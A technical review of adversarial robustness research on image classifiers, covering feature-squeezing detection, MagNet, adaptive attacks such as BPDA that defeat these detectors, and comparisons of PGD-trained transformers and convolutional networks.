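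Xu and colleagues used the maximum because different squeezers work against different attacks, and an operator doesn't know which attack to expect. But the maximum also selects the squeezer that most damages an unaltered image, which increases false alarms.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only unaltered images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. This step therefore requires no adversarial examples, whereas a detector trained to recognise attacks needs many and may learn to recognise only the attacks in its training data. But each check takes more computation than an ordinary prediction, because with three squeezers the classifier has to process four versions of every image.

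The L1 distance is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes. On MNIST the threshold was 0.0029, so the detector rejects an image if squeezing moves more than about 0.15% of the probability. The CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402 requires a shift of 57%, and the ImageNet threshold of 1.2128 a shift of 61%. These thresholds are much higher because squeezing greatly changes the predictions even on unaltered colour images.

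Using one threshold for all squeezers also makes some of them less sensitive to attacks. On CIFAR-10, to stay near 5% false positives when used alone, 5-bit rounding needs a threshold of 0.33, non-local means 0.29, and median smoothing 1.13. The joint threshold has to be at least as high as the one for median smoothing, so scores from the other two squeezers rarely reach it. Adding them to median smoothing raised the detection rate only from 83.6% to 84.5%. Xu and colleagues expected separate thresholds to work better but left this for later research.

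### The original detection results

The main experiment used eleven static attacks. The three untargeted ones were FGSM, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and DeepFool. BIM is PGD without the random start. DeepFool approximates the boundaries between classes with flat surfaces and searches for the smallest change to the image that crosses one.

The other eight came from four targeted attacks: the L∞, L2 and L0 versions of Carlini-Wagner, and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes the most influential pixels one after another. Each attack targeted the next class on the list in one run and the class to which the network gave the lowest probability in the other.

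Xu and colleagues ran each attack on the same 100 images per dataset and added an equal number of unaltered images to the resulting set. They used half the data to set the threshold and the other half to test the detector. They used all eleven attacks only on CIFAR-10. They left out DeepFool on MNIST because it made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet because it needed more memory than their computer had.

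The MNIST detector combined 1-bit rounding with a 2-by-2 median filter. The other two combined 5-bit rounding, a 2-by-2 median filter and non-local means. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that each detector flagged. Where there are two figures, the first is for the next class and the second for the least likely one.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
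| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | not tested |
| All attacks together | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| False positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

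On CIFAR-10, the detector was much weaker against the fastest attacks than its overall detection rate of 84.5% suggests. It missed almost four fifths of successful FGSM examples and nearly half of successful BIM examples. FGSM took 0.02 seconds per image, compared with 225 seconds for the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack, which the detector almost always caught. FGSM fooled the undefended network on 85% of the images, so roughly two thirds of all images would have been both misclassified and accepted by the detector. The overall rate is high largely because six of the eleven attacks were versions of Carlini-Wagner.

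The perturbation budgets were also small, at about 4/255 for FGSM and 2/255 for BIM, whereas tests of PGD training usually use 8/255.

The detector misses an attack when the network gives the same wrong answer before and after squeezing, because the score stays low. The 2-by-2 median filter raised accuracy on FGSM images only from 15% to 38%, so most of them remained misclassified.

Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM escaped detection because they make larger changes than the newer attacks, and squeezers are better at removing small ones. Their measurements don't support this for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM's largest pixel change averaged 0.008 and its L2 size averaged 0.37, both smaller than for the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attacks, which averaged at least 0.012 and 0.45. The attacks' goals may matter more. Unlike BIM, Carlini-Wagner aims for the smallest change that fools the model, and a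 change that only just succeeds may be easier to disrupt.

Detection also depends heavily on the squeezer's settings. On MNIST, a detector that used only 1-bit rounding caught 97.9% of successful BIM examples, but with 2-bit rounding it caught only 6.4%. The 2-bit filter has levels at 0, 0.333, 0.667 and 1, so when BIM raises a black pixel to 0.3, the filter rounds it to 0.333 instead of back to 0 and preserves the attack.

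Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that detected these same attacks best. The detection rates therefore somewhat overstate how well the method would detect unknown attacks. The rates for individual attacks are also imprecise because the samples are small.

On ImageNet, the false positive rate was 8.3%, well above the intended 5%, because the threshold did not carry over well to the unaltered images in the test half. The 2017 version of the paper by Xu and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 4.7% and a detection rate of 85.2%, using a slightly higher threshold. Its detector also caught more of the FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, but still only 27.1%.

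The detector flagged 20% to 25% of the attacks that failed to fool the classifier. Xu and colleagues saw this as a benefit for online services, because attackers often submit many images before one works. An operator who notices these attempts can block the attacker early.

### Comparison with MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017) independently proposed a similar detector in *MagNet*, using a learned filter instead of fixed ones. The filter is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and it is trained only on unaltered images. It learns what normal images look like and tends to pull an altered image back towards them.

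MagNet uses autoencoders in three ways. One detector measures how much an autoencoder's copy differs from the original image, since an unusual image is harder to reproduce. Another compares the classifier's outputs on the image and its copy, as feature squeezing does, but measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of the L1 distance. Images that pass the detectors go through a "reformer", an autoencoder whose copy replaces the original before classification. Feature squeezing has no repair step, so the classifier still mislabels any adversarial example that goes undetected.

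Xu and colleagues ran MagNet's detectors on their own models and adversarial examples. They adjusted feature squeezing's thresholds to match MagNet's false positive rate on each dataset.

| Dataset | False positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

The figures are detection rates for successful adversarial examples. MagNet did much better on MNIST, while feature squeezing did better on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing's detection rate also depends heavily on how many false positives are allowed. On MNIST, reducing the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.4% lowered detection from 98.2% to 78.75%. On CIFAR-10, reducing it from 4.9% to 1.3% lowered detection from 84.5% to 61.9%.

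Feature squeezing takes less work to set up than MagNet, which needs an autoencoder trained for each dataset. Both methods had been tested against attackers who did not adapt to them. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) describes MagNet's threat model as a grey box, in which the attacker knows the classifier and that MagNet protects it, but does not know MagNet's parameters. When Meng gave the attacker those parameters too, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the reformer every time.

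### Joining the 1-bit filter to PGD training

Xu and colleagues also put the 1-bit filter in front of a PGD-trained network and attacked the combination on all 10,000 MNIST test images. They measured accuracy with the filter in place and did not use the detector.

At ε = 0.2 and 0.3, PGD training alone was more accurate under attack than an ordinary network with the filter. The order reversed at ε = 0.4, beyond the budget used in training:

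| Defence | Accuracy at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 1-bit filter alone | 87.60% |
| PGD training alone | 14.84% |
| Both | 94.21% |

PGD training alone collapsed, probably because the attacker could now raise black pixels past the threshold of about 0.3 that such a network learns. These pixels are still below 0.5, so the 1-bit filter turns them back to black before they reach the network, which in effect raises the network's threshold. The combination did better than the filter alone, probably because the trained network is more robust to changes in the grey pixels at the edges of strokes, some of which the attack can still push across 0.5.

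The attacks in this experiment did not take the filter into account, so 94.21% does not measure the combination's accuracy against an adaptive attacker. Chen and colleagues ran a stricter test at ε = 0.3, using a 100-step attack that got its gradients from a smooth stand-in for the filter, as Athalye and colleagues had done. Accuracy on MNIST was 75.4% with the filter alone, 92.7% with PGD training alone and 97.3% with both, so combining them still helped against at least one attack designed to account for the filter.

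Stronger attacks might still lower that figure, as they did for a similar PGD-trained network. When Chen and colleagues continued PGD training on filtered images, the combination's accuracy fell to 92.9%, about the same as PGD training without a filter.

They found little or no benefit on other datasets. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, adding a filter raised the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack from 45.5% to at most 47.2%, with 5-bit rounding. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST, the 1-bit filter lowered accuracy under attack from 71.5% to 66.5% at ε = 0.1. Clothing has many shades of grey, so the filter removes information the network needs and leaves more pixels close enough to the cutoff for an attacker to flip.

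## How attackers defeat feature squeezing, and the authors' reply

Xu and colleagues reported detection rates from 84.5% on CIFAR-10 to 98.2% on MNIST, but they measured these against static attacks, which ignore the detector. An adaptive attacker must make the classifier choose a wrong class and also keep its prediction almost unchanged when the squeezers simplify the image. Other researchers did this within months. Since then, researchers have mostly argued about how much an attacker must alter an image to succeed.

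### The attacks on each squeezer and on the detector

In 2017, He, Wei and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. Feature squeezing suited this question because its squeezers are meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses. They drew 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and ran a Carlini-Wagner-type L2 attack on the rest.

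Median smoothing was easy to attack. The median of a window is the value of one of its pixels, or of two that tie, so a small change to that pixel passes through the filter. He et al. could therefore treat the filter as another layer of the network and compute gradients through it.

Rounding blocks the gradient, so the attackers relied partly on chance. They ran the attack without the rounding filter, and after each step they rounded the current image to see whether the network misclassified the rounded version too. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image that differed least from the original.

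To attack the joint detector, they followed the gradients of two copies of the network, one processing the original image and the other the smoothed image. They left the rounded image out of the gradients but included it when computing the detector's score. They counted an attack as successful only if the score stayed below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best on MNIST in an early version of Xu and colleagues' paper.

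The attacks on all the defences in the table succeeded on every image. The figures are the mean L2 size of the changes.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing (3×3 on MNIST, 2×2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction (1-bit on MNIST, 3-bit on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Joint detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing alone gave no protection. A 5-by-5 filter on MNIST even made the attack easier, with a mean change of 0.612, probably because it blurs the digits heavily. Rounding MNIST to one bit nearly tripled the change the attack needed, but rounding to three bits or more made almost no difference.

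In the CIFAR-10 column, the attack on the joint detector oddly needed a smaller change than the attack on colour reduction alone, although the joint detector includes the same colour reduction. A low score means that the network's prediction barely changes when the image is rounded. An image that beats the joint detector therefore also fools the network behind the rounding filter, unless the wrong class was only narrowly ahead. The colour-only attack should have found such images but evidently missed many of them, probably because it had no gradient from any squeezed image, whereas the smoothed copy in the joint attack steered it towards changes that survive simplification. All these figures are upper bounds on the change an attacker needs, and 0.945 is a loose one.

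Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, so 0.601 is small by comparison. The MNIST figure is harder to judge because it is well below the 8.4 that results from changing every pixel by 0.3, but is also enough to turn about 23 black pixels completely white.

### Why combining weak defences helped so little

On MNIST, an attacker had to change an image 23% more to evade the joint detector than to evade colour reduction alone. Each squeezer removes one kind of change, but the attacker can choose a change that survives both, such as turning two neighbouring pixels white.

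He and colleagues found much the same with two other combinations. One was an ensemble of specialist networks, each trained on some of the classes, which flags an image when the networks disagree. Fooling them all on MNIST took a mean change of 3.87, compared with 3.65 for fooling a single network with similar confidence. The other combined three detectors that separate teams had designed for CIFAR-10. Fooling this combination raised the mean change from 0.11 to 0.18, a larger relative increase, but the change was still invisible to a person. The three detectors also shared many weaknesses, since adversarial examples made to evade one also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

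The experiments show that a designer can't assume the strengths of weak defences add up when they are combined, even if the defences seem complementary. They don't prove that every such combination is weak. Athalye and colleagues later agreed, writing that ensembles of defences are usually not much stronger than their strongest part.

### The reply

He and colleagues shared their attack code, and Xu and colleagues ran it against the MNIST detector in the 2018 version of their paper. In their notation, the attack minimises:

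‖g(x′) − t‖ + λ · Δ(x, x′) + k · score(x′)

The first term measures how far the prediction g(x′) is from the output t that the attacker wants. The second measures the distance between x′ and the original image, and the third is the detector's score. The constants λ and k set the relative weights of the terms.

They ran the attack untargeted and with the same two targets as in their static tests. The table gives the share of 100 images on which it both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

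| Test on MNIST | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter, no cap on changes | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed filter, changes capped at 0.3 per pixel | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Randomised filter, no cap | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Randomised filter, attack on three cutoffs, no cap | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Xu and colleagues said the fall from 100% to 68% came from a better MNIST network and a much lower threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). The old threshold let squeezing move about 15% of the probability between classes, roughly a hundred times as much as the new one allowed.

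They also objected to attacks that don't limit how much a pixel can change. Such attacks can always cause an error, often by producing an image that a person would find suspicious or unrecognisable. In the successful untargeted examples, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.79. When the researchers clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, the usual limit for MNIST, almost none of the examples still worked.

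They proposed making the squeezers unpredictable. The 1-bit filter drew its rounding cutoff from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625, instead of always using 0.5. This reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. They then strengthened the attack by making it beat cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. Its success rate rose to 46.5%, but it required larger changes, with the mean L2 size for untargeted attacks rising from 2.80 to 3.63.

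### Weaknesses in the reply

The objection to unlimited changes is fair, but it also applies to much of the original evidence. In the static tests on MNIST, the largest pixel change averaged 0.66 or more for six of the ten attacks, including the L2 Carlini-Wagner attacks. Xu and colleagues counted those images as valid adversarial examples in their 98.2% detection rate. The successful untargeted adaptive examples had L2 perturbations less than half as large as those of the FGSM examples, which averaged 5.9.

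The 68% figure is also weak evidence about the detector. With no limit on changes, an attacker could replace a 3 with an unaltered picture of an 8. The classifier would almost always call it an 8, and the detector accepts about 96% of unaltered digits. An unlimited attack that succeeds on only 68% of images is therefore a poor one, as Athalye and colleagues warned about such results in general.

The capped result has a similar problem. The attack minimised the L2 size of the change, which favours strong changes to relatively few pixels, and was not optimised for a limit of 0.3 per pixel. If it raises a black pixel to 0.79, clipping reduces this to 0.3 and the 1-bit filter turns the pixel black again. An attack designed for the cap would concentrate on the grey pixels at the edges of strokes. In Chen and colleagues' test, an attack designed for this cap cut the accuracy of a network behind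 the 1-bit filter to 75.4%. Their attack didn't have to evade a detector, so the joint detector could well be harder to beat, but 1% probably understates what a capped attacker can do.

Xu and colleagues tested only MNIST, because they lacked a version of non-local means for the software that the attack used. Their argument about the threshold would have worked against them on CIFAR-10, where the published detector's threshold is 1.14, nearly four times as lenient as the 0.3076 that He and colleagues applied. He and colleagues' adversarial examples had a mean score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for unaltered images. The later detector uses a different network and different squeezers, so it might still detect those images, but not because its threshold is stricter.

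The reply also points out that the adaptive attack took about 20 seconds per image, about 60 times as long as the ordinary version. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument because a model is no more robust if an attacker needs ten seconds instead of one to find equally small changes.

Randomising the cutoff may protect less than the drop to 17% suggests. About 95% of the random cutoffs lie between 0.375 and 0.625, so a pixel that the attacker turns fully white stays white whatever the cutoff. The attacker only needs to make changes that work for most cutoffs. For the least likely class, the attack on three cutoffs succeeded more often against the randomised filter (28.5%) than the original attack had against the fixed one (24%), which also suggests that the original attack was weak.

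Three fixed cutoffs are also a crude way to represent a random filter. The designers of another defence, which randomly resizes and pads each image, had likewise tested it by attacking a small fixed set of random settings, which left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero by averaging the gradient over newly drawn settings at each step, a method called expectation over transformation.

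### Raising the strength of standard attacks

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) used the same networks and thresholds as Xu and colleagues but raised the settings of existing attacks to make them stronger. The attacks did not take the detector into account. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, κ, which determines how far the wrong class's raw score must exceed that of every other class. The original tests of feature squeezing had used κ = 10.

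A two-class example shows why a larger lead helps. Suppose squeezing halves the wrong class's lead. If the lead falls from 10 to 5, the probability of the other class rises from about 0.00005 to 0.0067. The distance between the two predictions is 0.013, well above the MNIST threshold of 0.0029, so the detector flags the image. If the lead falls from 40 to 20, both predictions give the wrong class a probability of almost 1, so the distance is practically zero and the image passes.

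Sharma and Chen also used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds an L1 penalty to Carlini-Wagner's L2 penalty and so tends to change fewer pixels, but by larger amounts. They ran the attacks on 100 randomly chosen images per dataset. The table shows how often the untargeted versions evaded the joint detector, with the mean L2 size of the changes in brackets.

| Dataset | κ | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | EAD |
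|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% (1.96) | 24% (2.29) |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% (2.47) | 80% (2.77) |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% (3.02) | 95% (3.26) |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% (3.59) | 97% (3.80) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% (0.27) | 46% (0.38) |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% (0.71) | 78% (0.88) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% (1.42) | 94% (1.55) |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% (2.83) | 100% (2.67) |

On MNIST, EAD at κ = 40 succeeded on 97% of images, while the adaptive attack in the reply had succeeded on 68% against the same detector. The adaptive attack was therefore far from the strongest possible, since EAD did better without being designed to evade the detector.

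The targeted versions also worked but needed larger changes. When the target was the least likely class, Carlini-Wagner evaded the detector on every MNIST image at κ = 40 and on 94% of CIFAR-10 images at κ = 50.

Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal, which is more convincing for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. Iterated FGSM beat the CIFAR-10 detector on every image with changes of at most 0.07 per pixel, about twice the usual budget of 8/255. On MNIST, the same attack needed changes of 0.9 and clearly damaged the digits. The MNIST examples from EAD and Carlini-Wagner also changed pixels by far more than 0.3, so none of these results directly contradicts the 1% in the reply.

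Xu and colleagues had partly anticipated this result. In a short follow-up to their first paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), they remarked that squeezing is so effective against the attacks partly because the attacks aim to change as little as possible. An attacker who accepts a slightly larger change removes much of the detector's advantage.

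### Gradients through the rounding step

The only real technical difficulty for the 2017 attack was that the rounding step has no usable gradient. Xu and colleagues saw this as an advantage over MagNet, whose learned filters let gradients through, which exposes it to what they called a trivial white-box attack. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues removed the difficulty with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the general form of the stand-in method mentioned earlier.

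Write g for the squeezer and f for the network. An attacker wants the gradient of f(g(x)) but can't compute a useful one through g. Since a squeezer is designed to leave an image looking much the same, g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can pretend that its slope is 1. BPDA runs the real squeezer and the real network forwards, then skips the squeezer on the way back:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

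For example, the 1-bit filter turns a grey pixel with a value of 0.42 into 0. The true gradient is zero, so it doesn't show which way to move the pixel. BPDA instead estimates how the loss would change if the pixel in the rounded image became slightly brighter. If the loss would rise, the attack brightens the original pixel. After four steps of 0.02, the pixel reaches 0.50 and the filter turns it white.

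Attackers therefore no longer need random restarts to get past the filter. The earlier attack optimised against the unrounded image, so its result might not survive rounding, while BPDA optimises against the rounded image from the start. Its gradients are approximate, so it often needs more steps, but the errors tend to even out over many of them. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes works much worse, because the attack then optimises against a different network from the one deployed. On ImageNet, they used BPDA to bypass colour reduction, one of several filters that another team had proposed as defences.

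### Later tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Two studies from 2019 tested the datasets that the reply had left out. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) ran an adaptive attack on feature squeezing for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, targeting a random wrong class, and succeeded close to 100% of the time in most cases. The mean L2 change was 5.67 for MNIST digits and 1.24 for CIFAR-10 images. The attack also worked on starting images unlike the training data. Making the MNIST network classify a CIFAR-10 photograph as a chosen digit took a mean L2 change of only 2.12.

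Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, used BPDA and added a term to the attack's loss for each of the detector's checks. They ran it on 1,000 images per dataset and limited every pixel change to 0.1 throughout the attack, so the result doesn't depend on clipping afterwards. With the threshold set to give 10% false positives, the detection rates were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
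|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | 89.2% | 73.7% |
| Adaptive, PGD loss | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Adaptive, Carlini-Wagner loss | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The detector flagged one in ten unaltered images but at most about one in fifty attacked ones. Loosening the threshold to allow 20% false positives raised detection of adaptive attacks to at most 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on ImageNet.

Yu and colleagues had a reason to attack feature squeezing hard, because they were promoting a rival detector, but undetected adversarial examples prove a weakness whoever finds them. A better caveat is that their perturbation limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255 and often leaves visible distortion. But the detector also did poorly at a limit of 0.03, just under 8/255. With 5% false positives on ImageNet, it caught only 30.4% of Carlini-Wagner examples, which were made without any knowledge of the detector.

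BPDA has since become a routine part of testing detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) applies it to the steps of its own detector that might block gradients, and adds a gradient-free attack as a further check. Feature squeezing still appears in comparisons, sometimes in a reduced form. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses only the 2-by-2 median filter. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues needed no larger a change to defeat this filter than to fool a network with no defence.

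## PGD training as the reference when architectures are compared

A network's robust accuracy depends on its training as well as its architecture, so if a new architecture and a standard one were trained differently, a gap in robust accuracy between them may be due entirely to training. Researchers often use PGD training as the reference because it has held up well under stronger attacks.

| Comparison | New network | Reference | What a lead for the new network shows |
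|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | New architecture, ordinary training | Standard network, PGD training | The architecture can do without adversarial training |
| Matched training | New architecture, PGD training | Standard network, same PGD training | The architecture is more robust under that recipe |
| Add-on | PGD-trained network with a new module | Same network and training without it | The module adds robustness, together with any losses or parameters it brings |

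A new architecture that does worse in a replacement test might still do better once both networks have PGD training. Matched training shows whether it does, but only for one training recipe, which may suit one network better than the other. The add-on test changes the least, but many modules come with their own loss functions, and then part of the gain comes from training.

Some papers make a weaker comparison in which neither network has had adversarial training. The debate about transformers began there.

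### Transformers and convolutional networks without adversarial training

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention, which lets every patch draw on every other. In 2021 several papers argued that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that these papers had compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, with ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million. The networks also differed in training data, training length and augmentation (random changes made to the training images to prevent overfitting).

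Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, on ImageNet for 100 epochs each. The two networks had almost identical clean accuracy, at 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, DeiT-S was more accurate, at 22.1% against 17.8%, but this budget is only about a quarter of the smallest difference between pixel values in an 8-bit image. At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet, both networks scored 0%.

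*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) reports a similar collapse for six convolutional networks and transformers. At 1/255, the transformer ViT-B had 30.9% accuracy and the convolutional ConvNeXt-S had 30.1%. At 2/255, ViT-B had 1.3% and ConvNeXt-S had 4.0%. At 4/255, all six were below 0.1%.

Without adversarial training, the ranking can also flip with attack strength when the networks have had the same kind of training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested a transformer and a ResNet, both trained on unlabelled images with a method called DINO. Under the weaker of two FGSM settings, the transformer kept 51.4% accuracy and the ResNet 24.7%. Under the stronger setting, the transformer kept 1.0% and the ResNet 5.7%.

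### The same comparison with adversarial training, row by row

Bai and colleagues then adversarially trained both networks at ε = 4/255, using one PGD step per image to save computation. They couldn't use the same recipe for both. DeiT-S normally trains with the AdamW optimiser and strong augmentation, but adding attacks to the augmented images made them too hard to learn from, and accuracy under five-step PGD was only about 4%. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised that accuracy to about 44%. ResNet-50 normally trains with SGD, a simpler optimiser. Its adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation.

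The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for the three networks they compared.

| Network | Parameters | Recipe | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | about 25 million | SGD, no strong augmentation | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | about 25 million | SGD, no strong augmentation | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | about 22 million | AdamW, strong augmentation | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

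DeiT-S leads the standard ResNet-50, which uses ReLU, by 9.09 points under AutoAttack. The two networks differ in architecture, optimiser, augmentation and activation function, and any of these could explain the lead, which would otherwise support the 2021 claims.

The GELU version of ResNet-50 changes only the activation function. GELU, the default in transformers, is similar to ReLU but smooth at zero. This change raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.10 points, which removed the transformer's lead. The remaining difference of 0.01 points would be five of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

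The DeiT-S result also depends on the training recipe. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with ResNet-50's optimiser and without strong augmentation, clean accuracy fell to 59.9% and accuracy under 100-step PGD fell to 31.9%. The latter figure is about the same as the ReLU ResNet-50's and more than 8 points below the GELU ResNet-50's. A researcher could therefore report the transformer as ahead of, level with or behind ResNet-50, depending on the recipe and the activation function.

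This experiment contradicts the claim that transformers are inherently more robust to small changes. It shows that, at about 25 million parameters, a convolutional network can match a transformer when each is trained with a recipe that suits it. It doesn't show that the two families are equal at every size, or under training with more attack steps. One-step training can collapse suddenly, but the AutoAttack results show that this didn't happen here.

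Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern with an attack that pastes up to four textured patches onto an image, covering at most 10% of it. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Adding two of DeiT-S's augmentation methods to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 52.4%. One of these methods, CutMix, pastes part of one training image into another, so the network trains on partly covered images. The transformer still kept its advantage on unattacked images that differ from the training data, such as corrupted photographs. Bai and colleagues attribute that advantage to self-attention itself.

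### Later ImageNet results

Neither family has a consistent lead in more recent comparisons. In *EasyRobust* (2025), an adversarially trained transformer, ViT-S/16, was 4.30 points more accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255 than a ResNet-50 of similar size. A standard ResNet-50 uses ReLU, so the activation function may account for much of this gap. VGG13, an early convolutional network, reached only 23.08%.

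The gap almost disappears between two newer designs, the convolutional ConvNeXt and the transformer Swin. In *RobustBlack* (2024), AutoAttack succeeded against the large robust ConvNeXt 25.95% of the time and against the large robust Swin 25.98%. For the medium-sized versions, the rates were 28.01% and 27.14%.

Comparing the robust ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L from RobustBench is fairer than most such comparisons. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that both trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation. The study's robust ResNet-101 trained on a shorter schedule with SGD. Ranking it against the other two would therefore reflect differences in training recipe as well as architecture, even though all three face the same attack and budget.

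Fine-tuning gives another ranking. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned pretrained networks on attacked images. In one of its rankings, the top four places went to two medium-sized convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50, each trained once with ordinary adversarial training and once with TRADES. But not all convolutional networks ranked high. The larger ConvNeXt-B came 24th with ordinary adversarial training, one place below a ViT-B trained with TRADES.

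### Width, depth and activation functions

Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that wider networks were more robust after PGD training. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) describes a later study by Huang and colleagues that varied the width and depth of each stage of an adversarially trained residual network. The results suggest that making the last stage narrower and shallower can improve robustness, so robustness may depend on where a network's parameters are as well as how many it has.

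According to another study that Valentim and colleagues review, the gain from a smooth activation function can also depend on other training choices, such as weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The 9-point gain from GELU on ResNet-50 therefore doesn't guarantee a similar gain in other setups.

A study of network size has to hold the attack budget fixed, but Marchetti and Ho (2022), in *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack*, changed both. They compared a ResNet with one whose layers were ten times as wide, and also raised ε in their software from its default of 0.1 to 8. After PGD training, the ordinary ResNet classified 81.11% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the wide one 40.25%. Marchetti and Ho nevertheless compare the second figure with the 2017 results for attacked images.

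The new budget of 8 was probably also a mistake. Marchetti and Ho's first experiment used a step size of 0.007843, or 2/255, which implies pixel values from 0 to 1. The value of 8 in the 2017 paper is on a scale from 0 to 255. If the software still expected values from 0 to 1, a budget of 8 would let the attacker replace the whole image. The measured similarity between attacked and original images fell to 0.000, which fits this explanation, though Marchetti and Ho suspected an error in the calculation. Their experiment gives no usable evidence about width.

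### Architecture search with NERO-Net

Architecture search uses a program instead of a human designer to try many networks and keep the best. Valentim and colleagues object that most searches for robust networks use adversarial training, which makes it hard to tell how much the architecture contributes to robustness. NERO-Net therefore trains every candidate normally.

The search starts from NSGA-Net, which an earlier search had found. In each generation, the program makes four copies of the current best network, changing the layers, connections or training settings. It trains each copy for 10 to 30 minutes on CIFAR-10 and scores it. Once candidates are accurate enough on clean images, the score combines that accuracy with accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. Valentim and colleagues ran the search five times, for 100 generations each.

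The search uses FGSM because a stronger attack would reduce every candidate's accuracy to almost zero, leaving nothing to select on. This is sensible, but it means the search selects for resistance to an attack already known to overstate robustness.

Another problem was that the measure of accuracy under attack counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. A network that labels every image a cat would score 100%, because it classifies the cat images correctly with or without an attack. The search drifted towards such networks, and Valentim and colleagues added a rule to penalise them.

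They then trained the best evolved network and NSGA-Net ten times each with the same ordinary recipe and ten times each with the same PGD recipe, which used seven attack steps at 8/255. The table gives average accuracy under attack, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The L2 attack at ε = 0.5 used two of AutoAttack's four component attacks.

| Training and attack | NSGA-Net, 3.37 million parameters | NERO-Net, 26.72 million parameters |
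|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, FGSM | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Ordinary, PGD with 20 steps | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| PGD training, PGD with 20 steps | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| PGD training, AutoAttack | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| PGD training, AutoAttack parts in L2 | 60.79% | 70.98% |

The evolved architecture failed as a replacement for PGD training. With ordinary training, its accuracy under PGD attack was 0.13%, compared with 50.75% for the PGD-trained NSGA-Net. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that it would be misleading to call their network robust on this basis.

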